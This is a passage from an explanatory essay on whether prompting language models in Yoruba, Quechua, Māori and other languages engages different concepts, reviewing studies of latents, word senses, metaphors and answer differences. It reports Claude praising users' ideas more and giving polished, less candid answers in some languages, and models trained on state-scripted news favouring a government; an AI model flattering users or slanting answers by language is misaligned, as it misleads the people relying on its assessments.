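The scores measure how words are used, so they also reflect mere differences in association, like the white and red wedding dresses. "Dog" could get a low score if people in one country mostly write about pets and people in another about dogs that herd reindeer. The high scores for relatives don't show that languages divide up families in the same way, because the method starts from pairs of words that dictionaries treat as equivalent. The word lists also come from northern Eurasia rather than the Andes, Nigeria or New Zealand.

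The scores also do not show that language shapes thought. People with similar ways of life may use words in similar ways because they talk about similar things, so culture alone could explain the scores. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need tasks that people can do without words, such as sorting objects or remembering where things were.

The result about concrete words may not hold. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, used Wikipedia in 35 languages and essays written for English tests by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. They found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, as universalists predict. They agree with Thompson and colleagues that meanings vary with cultural and geographic distance.

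### Emotions in 2,474 languages

In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues used a different clue, whether a language has one word for two concepts, to compare 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. Persian *ænduh* means both "grief" and "regret", while *dard*, in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both "grief" and "anxiety". Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

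Researchers worked out which emotions cluster together in each of 20 language families, then measured how well the clusters agreed between families. Agreement averaged 0.09 for emotion words and 0.35 for colour words, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When they kept only the pairs of families whose clusters agreed more than chance would explain, the averages were 0.22 for emotion and 0.41 for colour. Families that are geographically closer had more similar clusters.

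Jackson and colleagues also found a common structure across the 19 families they could test. In 13 of them, the best predictor of which emotions are grouped together was whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, and in the other six it was how strongly they arouse the body. As an exception, some languages in the Austronesian family, which includes Māori, use one word for "pity" and "love". Jackson and colleagues suggest that speakers of these languages may see pity as more positive, or love as more negative, than other people do.

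That may be right, but a shared word is weak evidence of a shared concept. Hungarian *hét* means both "seven" and "week", and Hungarians don't confuse the two. To tell whether a language with one word for pity and love has one concept or two, we would need to know when its speakers apply the word and what they infer from it, which a database of dictionaries doesn't record.

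## Does a prompt in Quechua, Yoruba or Māori engage different concepts?

No published study seems to have tested this directly, so the answer is unknown. The best-known studies of the middle layers used mostly European languages, Chinese and Arabic, and left out Quechua, Yoruba and Māori. Other researchers have since looked at how models represent Yoruba, and in one case Quechua, but they used words and sentences that translate easily into English, which can't reveal a conceptual difference. None of them reported results for Māori.

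*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) trained classifiers on models' internal representations of text in six African languages. It reports no earlier research of this kind on any African language.

The indirect evidence suggests that a model may not understand the prompt at all, or may understand it but give some of the words the meanings of their English translations.

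### How much text there is to learn from

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a public collection of web text in 193 languages. The number of words varies widely between languages.

| Language | Words | English words for each word |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.86 trillion | 1 |
| Māori | 86.8 million | about 33,000 |
| Yoruba | 42.8 million | about 67,000 |
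| Quechua (Ayacucho variety) | 17.3 million | about 165,000 |

Speaker numbers don't explain the order, since Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers and Māori has well under a million. The Quechua text would fill about 170 novels. Companies also train their models on books and their own collections, so the training data may include more text than this, but probably not enough to matter.

The text is also an odd sample of each language. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version of the collection, in which Bible websites supply more than half the documents for up to 25 languages. One of the most frequent words in the Ayacucho Quechua text is *diospa*, "of God", which adds a Quechua ending to the Spanish word *Dios*. Yoruba readers who checked a sample found that between 4 and 11 percent of the documents were in another language.

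Training on Bible translations matters for concepts because translators have to fit Quechua to distinctions already made in the source text. A model could learn the evidential endings *-mi* (witnessed) and *-si* (reported) from scripture, but its training text would include few ordinary conversations in which one person saw the rain and another only heard about it.

### Understanding the prompt

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) measured how well several models understood prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 32B scored 0.99 in English and 0.08 in Yoruba, but 0.87 in Pidgin, which shares many words with English. From English to Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.82 to 0.08, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B from 0.74 to 0.31. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.92 in Yoruba.

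*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* used prompts that sought harmful answers, so its scores may not carry over to everyday questions. But a model that scores 0.08 is hardly using Yoruba or English concepts to interpret what it reads. The best current assistants probably understand Yoruba at least as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out in December 2024, so it makes sense to ask which concepts a Yoruba prompt engages in them.

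### Yoruba and Quechua inside Gemma 4

Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, studied the latents of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 60 layers. They compared English with nine African languages, including Yoruba, and with Danish, Finnish and Quechua. They built 1,628 English sentences by putting the names of 44 cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half African and half Western, into 37 templates. Another Google model then translated the sentences.

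They trained a classifier on the English latents to tell whether a sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark, then applied it to the other languages. They also calculated the direction that separates sentences with African names from sentences with Western ones:

$$v = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_W}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_W \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average latent for the African names, $\mu_W$ is the average for the Western ones, and the division gives the direction a length of 1. A small angle between this direction in English and in Yoruba would mean that the model represents the contrast in a similar way in both languages. A third measure is how well the latents of one language fit those of English after the best possible rotation, with 1 as a perfect fit. The table gives results for layer 19.

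| Language | Classifier accuracy (chance is 25%) | Angle from English | Fit after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 26° | 0.79 |
| Finnish | 55% | 42° | 0.69 |
| Quechua | 51% | 51° | 0.50 |
| Yoruba | 26% | 76° | 0.60 |

In the model, Quechua is closer to English than Yoruba is by the first two measures but further away by the third, so how close Quechua is to English depends on the measure.

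The classifier did no better than chance in Yoruba. The model may not have understood the Yoruba sentences, or it may have stored the difference between a city and a food in a form that a classifier trained on English can't detect. Bad translations could also explain the result, and Said and Shock report no independent human check of them. Some of the original English sentences were strange too. The researchers used one template, which places something "in a region with a distinctive physical environment", for both Bamako, the capital of Mali, and couscous, although it only suits a place.

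The African languages did resemble one another. At layer 19, the cosine similarity between their Africa–West directions averaged 0.75, compared with 0.35 between an African language and Danish, Finnish or Quechua. Random errors in each language would have lowered the similarity among the African languages too, so the model probably treats them alike in some way. Scarcity of text alone doesn't explain this, because Quechua text is also scarce and Quechua's direction doesn't resemble theirs as closely. But the pattern was much weaker in a second model, Aya Expanse 32B, where the researchers had fewer languages to compare.

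Within Nigeria, Yoruba and Igbo were more similar to each other than they were, on average, to Hausa at 11 of the 12 sampled layers. Yoruba and Igbo belong to the same language family and Hausa to another, so the model seems to group languages partly by family, not only by country.

None of this shows that the model uses African concepts when it reads Yoruba. The Africa–West direction records which names go with which region, and an English speaker who knows that Bamako is in Mali makes the same distinction. Every sentence was also first written in English, so the sentences were unlikely to contain a distinction that only Yoruba speakers make.

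### Losing the word at the last step

A model can also work out the right answer but fail to express it in the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how two small models, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, translated 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. Neither model officially supports 11 of the target languages, including Yoruba.

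They used the logit lens to read a word from each of the last ten layers. If an earlier layer held a correct translation in any language but the source, they counted the model as having found the concept. When it translated Spanish *lento* ("slow") into Uzbek, for instance, a late layer held *chậm*, which is Vietnamese for "slow". They then calculated what share of the wrong answers came from losing a concept the model had already found:

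$$\text{share lost in translation} = \frac{\text{words found in an earlier layer but wrong at the end}}{\text{all words wrong at the end}}$$

If a model gets 100 of the 400 words right, and an earlier layer held a correct word for 180 of the 300 it gets wrong, the share is 60 percent. The average share was 59 percent for Llama-3.1 and 50 percent for Aya-23, and it was highest for languages with little text. For translation from Spanish into Marathi, an Indian language, it reached 91 percent in Llama-3.1.

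The method exaggerates this share for Yoruba. In the earlier layers, a correct word in any of 35 languages counted as success, but the final word had to match a listed Yoruba translation. The list averaged 1.4 Yoruba words for each concept, compared with 9.5 in Spanish, so the researchers would have marked many good Yoruba synonyms as wrong. Even so, it seems likely that models often find a concept but fail to turn it into the right word in the last few layers. In a small test, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 found about as many concepts as the smaller model but got more of the final words right.

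A clumsy answer in Yoruba is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Someone who judged a model's understanding of kinship by its written Yoruba would underestimate it.

English was the most common language among the correct words in the earlier layers, but accounted for only 31 percent of them in Aya-23 and 49 percent in Llama-3.1. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of text. If a model's concepts come from the languages most common in its training data, a Yoruba prompt may engage a mixture of English, Spanish and Chinese concepts.

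The results for Telugu may be more relevant to someone who writes to a model in Quechua, because they show what happens when the input is in the weak language. Aya-23, which doesn't officially support Telugu, found the right concept for 85 percent of the Spanish words but only 25 percent of the Telugu ones, so with Telugu it mostly failed at this step, before translation. Llama-3.1 did much better with Telugu, so this too depends on the model.

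The experiment supports only limited conclusions about concepts, because Bafna and colleagues kept general words and removed highly specific cultural terms. They also counted a concept as found only if the lens showed a translation of it, so they would have missed a concept with no equivalent in other languages even if the model had it.

### What Tiny Aya's features show about Yoruba

A feature that responds only to Yoruba text might represent a distinction that only Yoruba speakers make. In *Inside Tiny Aya*, a 2026 post on Cohere Labs' community site, independent researcher Farseen Shaikh reports the results of a search for features tied to single languages. Cohere Labs designed Tiny Aya, a small model, for more than 70 languages, whereas many models learn English first and other languages incidentally.

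Shaikh trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 28 of the model's 36 layers. He ran them on the same set of about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages. In the main version of the model, about 76 percent of the features were active across many languages and scripts, 6 percent mostly in one script and 1.4 percent mostly in one language. Most of the rest fit none of these groups.

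That 1.4 percent is 226 features, and more than half of them belong to Irish or Welsh. Forty of the 61 languages have at most one such feature. The examples Shaikh checked by hand respond to grammar, such as a Javanese relative pronoun and the endings of Nepali verbs. So this layer shows little sign of a separate set of concepts for each language.

However, as with the features that Harrasse and colleagues scored, languages could share a feature even where their concepts differ. Sentences that say the same thing in 61 languages are also unlikely to reveal meanings that only one of those languages expresses.

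Shaikh also counted how many features are active for an average token, which he calls density. The figure was about 218 for Yoruba, 143 for English, 90 for Gujarati and 645 for Irish. Shaikh says he doesn't know what density means, and nothing in the study shows that a Yoruba word engages more concepts than an English one. The model might be doing more work on Yoruba or representing the same thing several times over, or the autoencoder might need many weak features to describe latents that it handles badly. The way the tokenizer splits words doesn't seem to explain the differences, because the languages with the most fragmented words were, if anything, slightly less dense.

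Features tied to a language also reveal little about how well the model answers in it. In one test, Tiny Aya wrote in perfect Thai that Ayutthaya, the former capital of Thailand, was an Indian television actress. Across 30 Thai answers, the activity of the model's Thai features was almost unrelated to the quality of the answer.

Six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu) were missing from the text used to train the autoencoders. Yoruba was included, but without the other six it is hard to say whether its results are typical of African languages. Cohere Labs also reports results from only one layer and one training run, and gives no figures for Quechua or Māori. Shaikh trained the autoencoders to use 64 features at once, but they let about 140 be active, which may have made some features look more widely shared than they are.

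### English senses in other languages

A model's answers can show which meanings it gives a word, which its features can't. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) looked for words that models use with senses from another language. In one example, a model uses the French *cravate* ("necktie") for something that pulls a horse's saddle. English "tie" can mean a necktie or a thing that fastens, but *cravate* has only the first sense.

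They took the 100 English words with the most meanings in a standard database and had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages. Then they asked 16 models, in each language, for five meanings of each translated word and three example sentences per meaning. Another model compared the answers with dictionary entries in that language. The spilling rate is the share of meanings that the dictionary didn't support. The average rate across languages ranged from 20 percent for Apertus-70B to 41 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

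| Model | German | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 12% | 13% | 27% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 25% | 31% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 23% | 31% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 54% | 47% |

Some unsupported meanings don't come from English, because many words have fewer than five meanings and even a model with perfect French would have to invent the rest. Badanin and colleagues took the meanings that Llama models had got wrong, translated them into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70 percent were English senses. Some may have matched by chance, because the researchers had picked English words with unusually many senses, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the matches.

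These rates are rough estimates. The judging model disagreed with native speakers 23 percent of the time, which is higher than the rate at which Apertus produced unsupported meanings. Almost every model also did far worse in Spanish than in Italian or Portuguese, although there is plenty of Spanish text to learn from. The cause is more likely a gap in the Spanish dictionary entries than a fault shared by so many models. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since four different judges ranked the models in nearly the same order.

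This is the nearest thing to evidence that models carry English concepts into other languages, because a wrong sense changes what the word applies to. But the benchmark tests words on their own, and a model that lists a false sense of *cravate* may still use the word correctly in a sentence. The benchmark also leaves out Quechua, Yoruba and Māori. Spilling should be more common in languages with less text, and the high rates for Hindi fit that, but the problem with Spanish shows how easily comparisons between languages can go wrong.

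### Metaphors for death

A model might know what a word covers and still think about the thing as an English speaker would. To study this, Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. Five versions of the prompt asked for a metaphor associated with the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, and a sixth named no culture. They collected 20 answers for each combination of concept and version, or 600 metaphors, all in English.

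They turned each metaphor into a vector and measured the distance between two metaphors as one minus their cosine similarity, so identical sentences have a distance of 0. Although the prompt asked the model to avoid clichés, its metaphors hardly varied for some combinations of concept and culture. The average distance was 0.07 for death in India and 0.08 for death in China, compared with 0.23 for freedom when the prompt named no culture. Of the 20 answers about death in India, 17 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it joining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of those for China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

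The researchers also checked whether the answers with no named culture were closer to the American ones than to the others. They made 20 comparisons, pairing each concept with each of the four other countries. The answers with no named culture were significantly closer to the American ones in six comparisons, three of which were about death. They were closer to the other country's answers in two, Japan for success and Brazil for freedom, and the remaining 12 showed no clear difference. About one comparison in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance, so the leaning towards American metaphors is real but inconsistent.

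Chang and colleagues suspect that the model translates a dominant way of thinking into local imagery. The clay pot metaphor doesn't fit this explanation well, because it expresses an Indian way of thinking about death, with its own view of what happens to the self. But the model gives this metaphor nearly every time, as if all Indians thought of death in terms of one school of philosophy. Part of the distance between the default and the Indian answers may also come from vocabulary, because a metaphor about a stepwell will be far from one that names no place, even if both say the same thing about success.

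More importantly for a Quechua or Yoruba speaker, the experiment changed the country named in the prompt but not the language. It therefore doesn't show whether a prompt in Hindi would have produced the clay pot more often, less often or equally often.

### An experiment with Māori siblings

To find out whether a prompt's language engages different concepts, researchers need a case where the language and English classify the same things differently and speakers agree on the right answer. The Māori sibling terms are a better test case than Yoruba *mọ̀*, whose meaning philosophers dispute, or the Quechua evidentials, for which there is much less text.

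In Māori, men and women use different words for every kind of sibling. An elder brother, for example, is a man's *tuakana* but a woman's *tungāne*. There are eight combinations of the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and whether the sibling is older or younger. A model that uses one Māori word for "elder brother", one for "younger sister" and so on, whoever is speaking, can be right in at most four of them.

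The researchers would write short stories in Māori about families, without using any of the four sibling terms, and ask the model which of those terms one character would use for another. They should also ask simple questions about the stories, such as who was born first. If the model can't answer those, its mistakes with the sibling terms aren't evidence about its concepts.

They would then test the model's inferences from anonymous letters. If a letter mentions *tōku tungāne*, the model should infer that the writer is a woman. If it mentions *tōku tuakana*, the model should infer that the sibling is older but might be a brother or a sister. A model that has replaced *tuakana* with "elder brother" will infer that the sibling is male. Such letters are easy to write in Māori because *ia* means both "he" and "she".

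A model could pass both tests because it has learned what the words mean, just as an English speaker can. To see whether the language of the prompt changes how the model sorts things, the researchers would describe three pairs of people without any sibling terms:

- a man and the boy his parents had before him
- a woman and the girl her parents had before her
- a woman and the boy her parents had before her

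A test could describe three pairs of siblings: two boys, two girls, and an older boy with a younger girl. Prompts in Māori and English would ask whether the second or the third pair is more like the first. Māori uses *tuakana* for the older child in the first two pairs, while English uses "brother" for the older child in the first and third. If the model chose the second pair more often in Māori than in English, the language would be affecting its categories. Some of the English prompts should say that the families are Māori, in case the model is responding to the culture rather than the language.

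Māori speakers and people who speak only English would need to answer the same questions. Their answers might differ only slightly, since nearly all Māori speakers also speak English. If people's answers don't change with the language, there is no reason to expect the model's answers to change.

In an open model, activation patching could show whether the distinction is present in the middle layers. The researchers would run the model on *He kaha tōku tungāne* ("My brother is strong") and copy the latent at the end of *tungāne* into an English prompt, in place of the word "sibling": "My sibling is strong. The person speaking is a". They would do the same with *tuahine*, a man's sister, and with the English words "brother" and "sister". For each word $w$, they would calculate

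$$\ell(w) = \log \frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}$$

from the model's next-word probabilities, and then

$$D = \left[\ell(\textit{tungāne}) - \ell(\textit{tuahine})\right] - \left[\ell(\text{brother}) - \ell(\text{sister})\right]$$

If the latent for *tungāne* contained only the information in "brother", and likewise for *tuahine* and "sister", $D$ would be close to 0. Suppose instead that *tungāne* raised the probability of "woman" to 80 percent and *tuahine* lowered it to 20 percent, with "man" making up the remainder in each case, and that both English words left "woman" and "man" equally likely. Then $D$ would be about 2.8, and the latent would carry a distinction that the English word doesn't make, even if the logit lens showed "brother" at that layer.

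A $D$ near 0 would be harder to interpret. The model might have lost the distinction, or might store it at another position in the sentence or in a form it can't use in an English prompt. Copying the same latents into a Māori prompt would help tell these possibilities apart. If the model also failed the letters about *tungāne*, the simplest explanation would be that it reads the word as "brother".

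## Does changing the language change the answers?

Answers are easier to compare than latents because researchers can question any assistant, including commercial ones whose parameters they can't see. When the language of a question changes, the tone of the answer often changes too, and sometimes so does the advice or political slant. These changes alone don't show that the model is using different concepts.

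### Asking for advice

The largest set of answers comes from Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising them whether to take a new job. The conversations took place within two weeks in May, according to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude versions and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

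For each conversation, Claude itself marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its answers had expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together and used these patterns to reduce the list to four axes. Each axis has a group of values at each end, and answers that express more of one group usually express less of the other.

| Axis | Strongest lean one way | Strongest lean the other way |
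|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | warmth in Hindi and Arabic | rigour in English and Russian |
| Deference or caution | deference in Arabic | caution in English |
| Depth or brevity | depth in English | brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | candour in Dutch | execution in Indonesian |

"Execution" here means giving a polished, confident answer instead of pointing out what is uncertain. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrases and humour, and praised people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. Two people asking about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

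The conversations came from different people, though, and weren't translations of one another. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, but such controls can miss a lot, such as differences in users' age or profession. Claude's labels could also be biased, for example if it counts an ordinary Arabic courtesy as a sign of warmth. The four axes capture only 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so languages may differ in many other ways. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable.

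In a smaller study, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) kept the questions the same across languages. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, leaving out anything that pointed to a particular culture, and had a model translate the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small or medium-sized open models answered every request ten times in each language, and another model graded the answers out of 5.

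The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the grading model scored Hindi text lower regardless of content, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

They then translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The model matched most answers to the culture associated with the original language, although the questions had given no hint of a culture. But it had to choose one of the six, and a single mention of rupees might have been enough to decide its choice. Some of this adaptation is useful. Someone who asks in Hindi how to start a business probably lives in India and needs Indian tax rules more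 than American ones.

The language of a question also affected which facts a model got right. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 questions about the customs and culture of 29 regions, and found that the accuracy of Qwen3-14B varied significantly between languages. They also added various random strings of characters to the questions. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whichever string they used, so sensitivity to small changes in the prompt probably doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. The language of a question apparently affects which facts about a country a model answers correctly, even if the model represents different languages in much of the same space.

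### Surveys and personality tests

If prompting a model in a language made it adopt the outlook of that language's culture, its moral judgements in each language should resemble those of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They took 13 questions from two international surveys, which ask people whether actions such as divorce, cheating on taxes or accepting a bribe can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked the model each question ten times in each survey language and averaged the answers.

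To represent a country, they combined its languages in the same proportions as the questionnaires that people had filled in there. The model's score for Nigeria, for example, is 55 percent English, 28 percent Hausa, 14 percent Yoruba and 3 percent Igbo. The distance between two countries $a$ and $b$ is then

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{a,i} - x_{b,i}\right)^2}$$

where $x_{a,i}$ is country $a$'s average answer to question $i$ and $n$ is the number of questions. Vicario and colleagues calculated these distances once from the model's answers and once from people's.

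The model's answers varied by language, but the variation didn't reproduce the differences between countries. The answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also showed a smaller gap between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries and the rest of the world than the surveys did.

On bribes, tax cheating and fare dodging, the model's answers were close to 1 in almost every country, stricter than people's answers. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers differed much less between countries than people's do, and stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries. But on political violence, which people reject nearly everywhere, the model's answers were widely spread, and many were near the middle of the scale.

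Some of the compression is built into the method. Peru and Argentina used only Spanish questionnaires, so the model's scores for them are identical. Kenya's score is 86 percent English, so on any question it can differ from Britain's by only 14 percent of the gap between the model's Swahili and English answers. A Peruvian and an Argentine who write in Spanish will get the same answers only because the prompt doesn't tell the model which country they live in. The study can't show how the model would answer in Quechua or Māori, because the surveys used only Spanish in Peru and only English in New Zealand.

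Personality tests give a similar result. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* describes a study in *Royal Society Open Science* in which Chinese researchers gave five assistants (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat) a standard 60-question test in English and Chinese, 30 times each. Le Chat, which is French, also took the test in French. The profiles of several assistants changed with the language. But according to RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), the profiles did not reflect the way of thinking of the countries where the assistants were built.

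*AIPsychoBench* compares models' scores on a range of psychological scales in English and other languages. The widest gap in Arabic was on questions about how far a person's self-worth depends on God's love. Scores there were higher than in English by 20.2 percent of the maximum score, which would be about 1.4 points on a question with a maximum of 7.

Psychologists have found that people, too, score differently depending on the language of a questionnaire. *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, from the Catalan university UOC, describes a test of whether ChatGPT does the same. But the comparison with people may be misleading. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. A model's higher score in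 Arabic may mean only that Arabic text about self-worth mentions God more often.

### Why the answers differ

The differences could come from the training text in each language, the language's conversational norms, weaker training in how to behave, or different concepts. Several of these causes may act at once, and comparing finished assistants seldom separates them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes this point about political opinions, noting that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the rules for moderating its answers.

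Training text is the best-supported explanation, because researchers have changed it and watched the answers change. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what models write about governments, particularly China's. They first searched the Chinese part of a public collection of web text that developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

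They then trained copies of a Llama-2 model on more Chinese text. One copy got news articles that the government had scripted, another got unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third got ordinary web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

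When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China an autocratic country, as did the copy trained on 64,000 documents of ordinary web text. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country. This training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese, which shares many characters, and therefore many tokens, with Chinese.

Commercial assistants show the pattern we would expect from this experiment. Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about Chinese politics to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers in a single language, without knowing which prompt each answer came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When a model judged the answers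 instead, the gap was wider for larger models, with 88 percent for Claude Opus and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet.

The researchers also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. These findings are correlations, and companies don't reveal enough about their training data for anyone to trace particular answers to it. But together with the Llama-2 experiment, they make a strong case that training text in a language can change a model's answers in that language.

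A model's middle layers can be close to English words even when its final answer differs from the one it would give in English. Llama-2 leans heavily towards English in those layers, yet a modest amount of Chinese text was enough to change its answers in Chinese.

Conversational norms are a more natural explanation for the warmth of Claude's answers in Hindi and Arabic. Speakers of different languages have different customs for criticizing or making requests, and Anthropic suggests that Claude may be following them. Researchers could test this by asking Hindi and Russian speakers for feedback on the same business plan and checking whether their feedback differs as Claude's does.

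A change in the substance of an answer is harder to explain by norms alone. Chang and colleagues changed only the country in their metaphor prompts, but *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment that varied language and culture separately. The experiment gave ChatGPT-4o a story about a friend who might be depressed. The people in the story were bilingual, either Chinese speakers living in China or English speakers living in the United States. The key message was in either Chinese or English.

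| | Message in English | Message in Chinese | People in the United States | People in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of depression | 68.2 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Likelihood of recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Writing the message in Chinese lowered the depression rating, while describing the people as living in China raised it. If the model had only taken the Chinese text as a sign that the people were Chinese, both changes should have moved the rating in the same direction. These effects were small, but changing the language alone also produced a sizable nine-point drop in the likelihood of recommending a therapist. This may be because people recommend therapists less often in Chinese text, or because the model treats the suggestion as less polite in Chinese, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

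Developers also train assistants to be careful and honest, and this training may work less well in some languages. Anthropic raises the possibility that Claude expresses the intended values more consistently in languages with more data. That would fit the finding that Claude was most cautious in English, but it fits less well with the finding that Claude was most candid in Dutch, which has far less text than English. Anthropic's earlier evaluations also found that Claude handles sensitive requests differently across languages, and weaker safety training should matter most for these requests.

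Two models in Jain and Chopra's study show how much this later training can affect answers. Sarvam-m, which its developers adapted for India, gave better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral gave better ones in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Both started from the same Mistral model, so their original training text can't explain the difference.

None of these studies rules out different concepts, but their results don't require them either.

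### Why the answers don't settle the question of concepts

A model's answer depends on the facts it has learned, the opinions it repeats, the style it predicts the user would like, and how it interprets the words. Only the last of these is about concepts. Claude could call a business plan promising in Hindi and unrealistic in Russian because it mentioned the good idea in one answer and the bad sales forecast in the other, even if its concepts of "promising" and "unrealistic" are the same in both languages.

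The Llama-2 copy that called China a democratic country is harder to interpret. It may have learned different claims about China while keeping the same concept of democracy, or it may have learned to use the Chinese word for democracy, *mínzhǔ*, for a wider range of political systems.

A model's answers about democracy could differ between Chinese and English because the words have different meanings or because the model expresses different opinions. One could test this by describing an invented country with a single ruling party and no contested elections, then asking in both languages whether it is a democracy. If the model said yes in Chinese and no in English, the words would seem to have different meanings. If it said no in both languages but still called China a democracy in Chinese, the difference would be one of opinion. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were,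 so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Similarly, the scattered answers about political violence could have come from different readings of the phrase. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depend on the severity and context it assumes. If the wording in one language suggests broken windows and in another suggests assassinations, the model could apply the same moral standard in both languages and still give a 5 in one and a 1 in the other. We can't tell from a rating between 1 and 10 whether this reflects a conceptual difference or only an imperfect translation of the question.

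Getting the same answer in every language is no more conclusive than getting different ones. The model condemned bribery in almost every language, but its answers could still differ on whether a present for a teacher counts as a bribe. Later training may also have taught it to condemn anything that sounds like a crime, in any language. Similarly, a model can name the Loire as the longest river in France in both French and English without representing the concept of a *fleuve*, a river that flows into the sea.

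Matching answers can therefore hide a conceptual difference until a question covers a case where the concepts differ. A model that reads Māori *tuakana* (an elder sibling of the same sex) as "elder brother" will be right when the word is used of a man's sibling but wrong when it is used of a woman's. General surveys are unlikely to include such cases, because survey writers choose questions that translate well.

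### Reasoning in another language

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can keep the question and answer in English and change only the language of the reasoning. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* does this with two short phrases. The first, a translated opening, starts the model reasoning in, say, Hebrew. When the reasoning ends, the researchers insert a second phrase, in which the model says it will answer only in English. All the final answers are then in one language, so the researchers can compare how varied they are.

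The researchers collected 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. Another model judged whether each new answer was essentially the same as an earlier one, and sorted the 15 into groups. The Distinct Score is

$$D = \frac{C}{M}$$

where $C$ is the number of groups and $M$ is the number of answers. If 15 answers fall into six groups, the score is 40 percent. The table turns the scores for two models back into the average number of different answers out of 15. DeepSeek-14B is a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further.

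| Language of the reasoning | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Chinese | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Malay | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Occitan | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Norwegian | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Hebrew | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| A different language for each answer | 6.6 | 7.8 |

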